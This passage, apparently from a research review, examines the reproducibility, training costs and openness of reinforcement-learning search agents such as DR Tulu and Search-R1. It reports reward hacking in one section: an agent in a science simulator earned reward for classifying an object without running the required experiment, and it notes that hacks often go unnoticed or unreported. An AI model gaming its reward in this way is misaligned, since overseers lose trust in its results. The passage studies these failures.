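| Paper search | Semantic Scholar | Google Scholar |
| Training steps | 4,000 | 315 |

Terzolo and colleagues trained with DR Tulu's questions, criteria and reward terms, which shows that another group can reuse them. Their rebuild does not confirm DR Tulu's results, because they measured reward on their own 341 validation questions and ran none of DR Tulu's four benchmarks. Their new method made no clear difference on this task, with a gain of 0.7% ± 1.7%.

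The paper's code has a switch that turns off the check on whether sources support the cited claims, but the paper does not give the setting used for the reported runs. The run with the new method made about 260,000 tool calls at 3.9 per rollout, which implies roughly 67,000 rollouts. It also made between 50,000 and 100,000 judge calls, or about one per rollout. That leaves few calls for checking claims one by one, so the check may well have been off.

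Reusing a project's data can also raise questions about the original work. Terzolo and colleagues say that part of DR Tulu's released training data comes from ScholarQA-CS2, which is also one of DR Tulu's benchmarks, but Shao and colleagues do not list it as a source. The name may be only a label, since the benchmark's test set has just 100 questions, but any overlap would inflate DR Tulu's score on that test. The training data is public, so others can check it for overlap.

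Search-R1 has had far more reuse. Terzolo and colleagues used its Wikipedia corpus and retrieval method for another of their environments, but based the reward on F1. Xu and colleagues' reproduction of Search-R1 still fell short of the published score, so open code, open data and a reward with no judge do not guarantee the same result.

Other groups have reused Alibaba's work mainly by using its model weights. Xie and colleagues, for example, started SlimSearcher from Tongyi DeepResearch. This reuse shows that the model works, but it doesn't test whether training with the same reward would produce it again. Test scores also depend on the evaluator's setup. When Shao and colleagues evaluated Tongyi DeepResearch and WebExplorer with their official code, they replaced the model that summarizes web pages with a small Qwen model, which could have lowered both agents' scores.

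Rerunning a method can be more informative than rerunning a whole project. In the two outside reruns of C-GRPO, for instance, its large lead over plain GRPO did not carry over to other groups' data.

### What a repeat would cost

DR Tulu's final run took about 27,000 GPU-hours, or 70 days on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The cold start took 136 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the final run would cost about $67,000, excluding any fees for searching or judging.

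Those fees are not trivial. The run produced about a million rollouts (4,000 steps, 32 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question), and the judge marks one criterion per call. With ten criteria per question, the rubric alone requires about ten million calls.

Upwork's plain GRPO run took 12.9 hours on eight H100s, or about 103 GPU-hours, for roughly 81,000 rollouts. That is under 5 GPU-seconds per rollout, compared with about 95 for DR Tulu. Upwork's smaller model explains some of the difference, and DR Tulu's waits for rate-limited outside services probably explain much of the rest. Anyone repeating the DR Tulu run under the same rate limits would still have to pay for GPUs while they sit idle.

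Repeating part of a training run is more realistic than repeating all of it. DR Tulu made most of its gain in the first 1,900 steps, which used a little over a third of the GPU-hours. Properly testing a change to the reward, with three full runs for each of two rewards, would take about 160,000 GPU-hours, which helps explain why so many comparisons in this field rest on one short run per reward.

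### Why silence about hacks means little

Few of these projects report a reward hack, but the lack of a report is weak evidence that a project has none, unless its team looks hard for hacks and reports what it finds. A hack gets into a paper only if the agent finds it, someone notices it and the team decides to write about it. As an invented example, suppose 40 of 80 projects have a hack, half of those 40 teams notice it, and half of the teams that notice report it. Ten projects then report a hack, and 30 of the other 70 still have one, so the lack of a report lowers the chance of a hack only from 50% to 43%.

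Papers also tend to present the recipe that worked. The WebSailor-V2 team says it tried "many different algorithms and tricks" but doesn't list the ones that failed.

A reward rule is sometimes the only evidence of a hack. In one of Upwork's other environments, a text-based science simulator, an agent could collect much of the reward for classifying an object without running the required experiment. Terzolo and colleagues cut the reward for such rollouts to a quarter, and they mention the hack only in an appendix, as the reason for the cut. An unexplained cap or penalty in another recipe may also have been added to counter a hack.

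Short runs, such as WebSailor's, can also end before a slow hack like some of those that Wang and colleagues planted would appear.

Counting reported failures would therefore penalize the most open teams. DR Tulu's list of problems is long partly because its team published so much about its runs. Training logs and sample rollouts from several stages would be better evidence than a statement that nothing went wrong, because outsiders could check them for reward hacks.

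### Chinese and Western projects

Two of the three agents with a full release are American, but this may reflect the type of institution more than the country. Both came largely from universities and a non-profit institute, though Google Cloud researchers took part in Search-R1. Salesforce, the American company in the comparison, released nothing, while Alibaba released weights and evaluation code. Moonshot AI never released the weights it had promised.

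The type of project does not fully explain how much was released. ASearcher was backed by a large company and released everything, while WebThinker came from a university group and released neither training code nor training data. The sample is only seven agents, chosen by one American team, so any remaining difference between countries is too small to separate from chance.

Openness about failures does not differ consistently by country either. Salesforce, an American company, published the curves of its runaway tool calls, whereas Alibaba, a Chinese one, described its collapses without showing them. But Li Auto and AgentScope, which are also Chinese, reported their setbacks openly.
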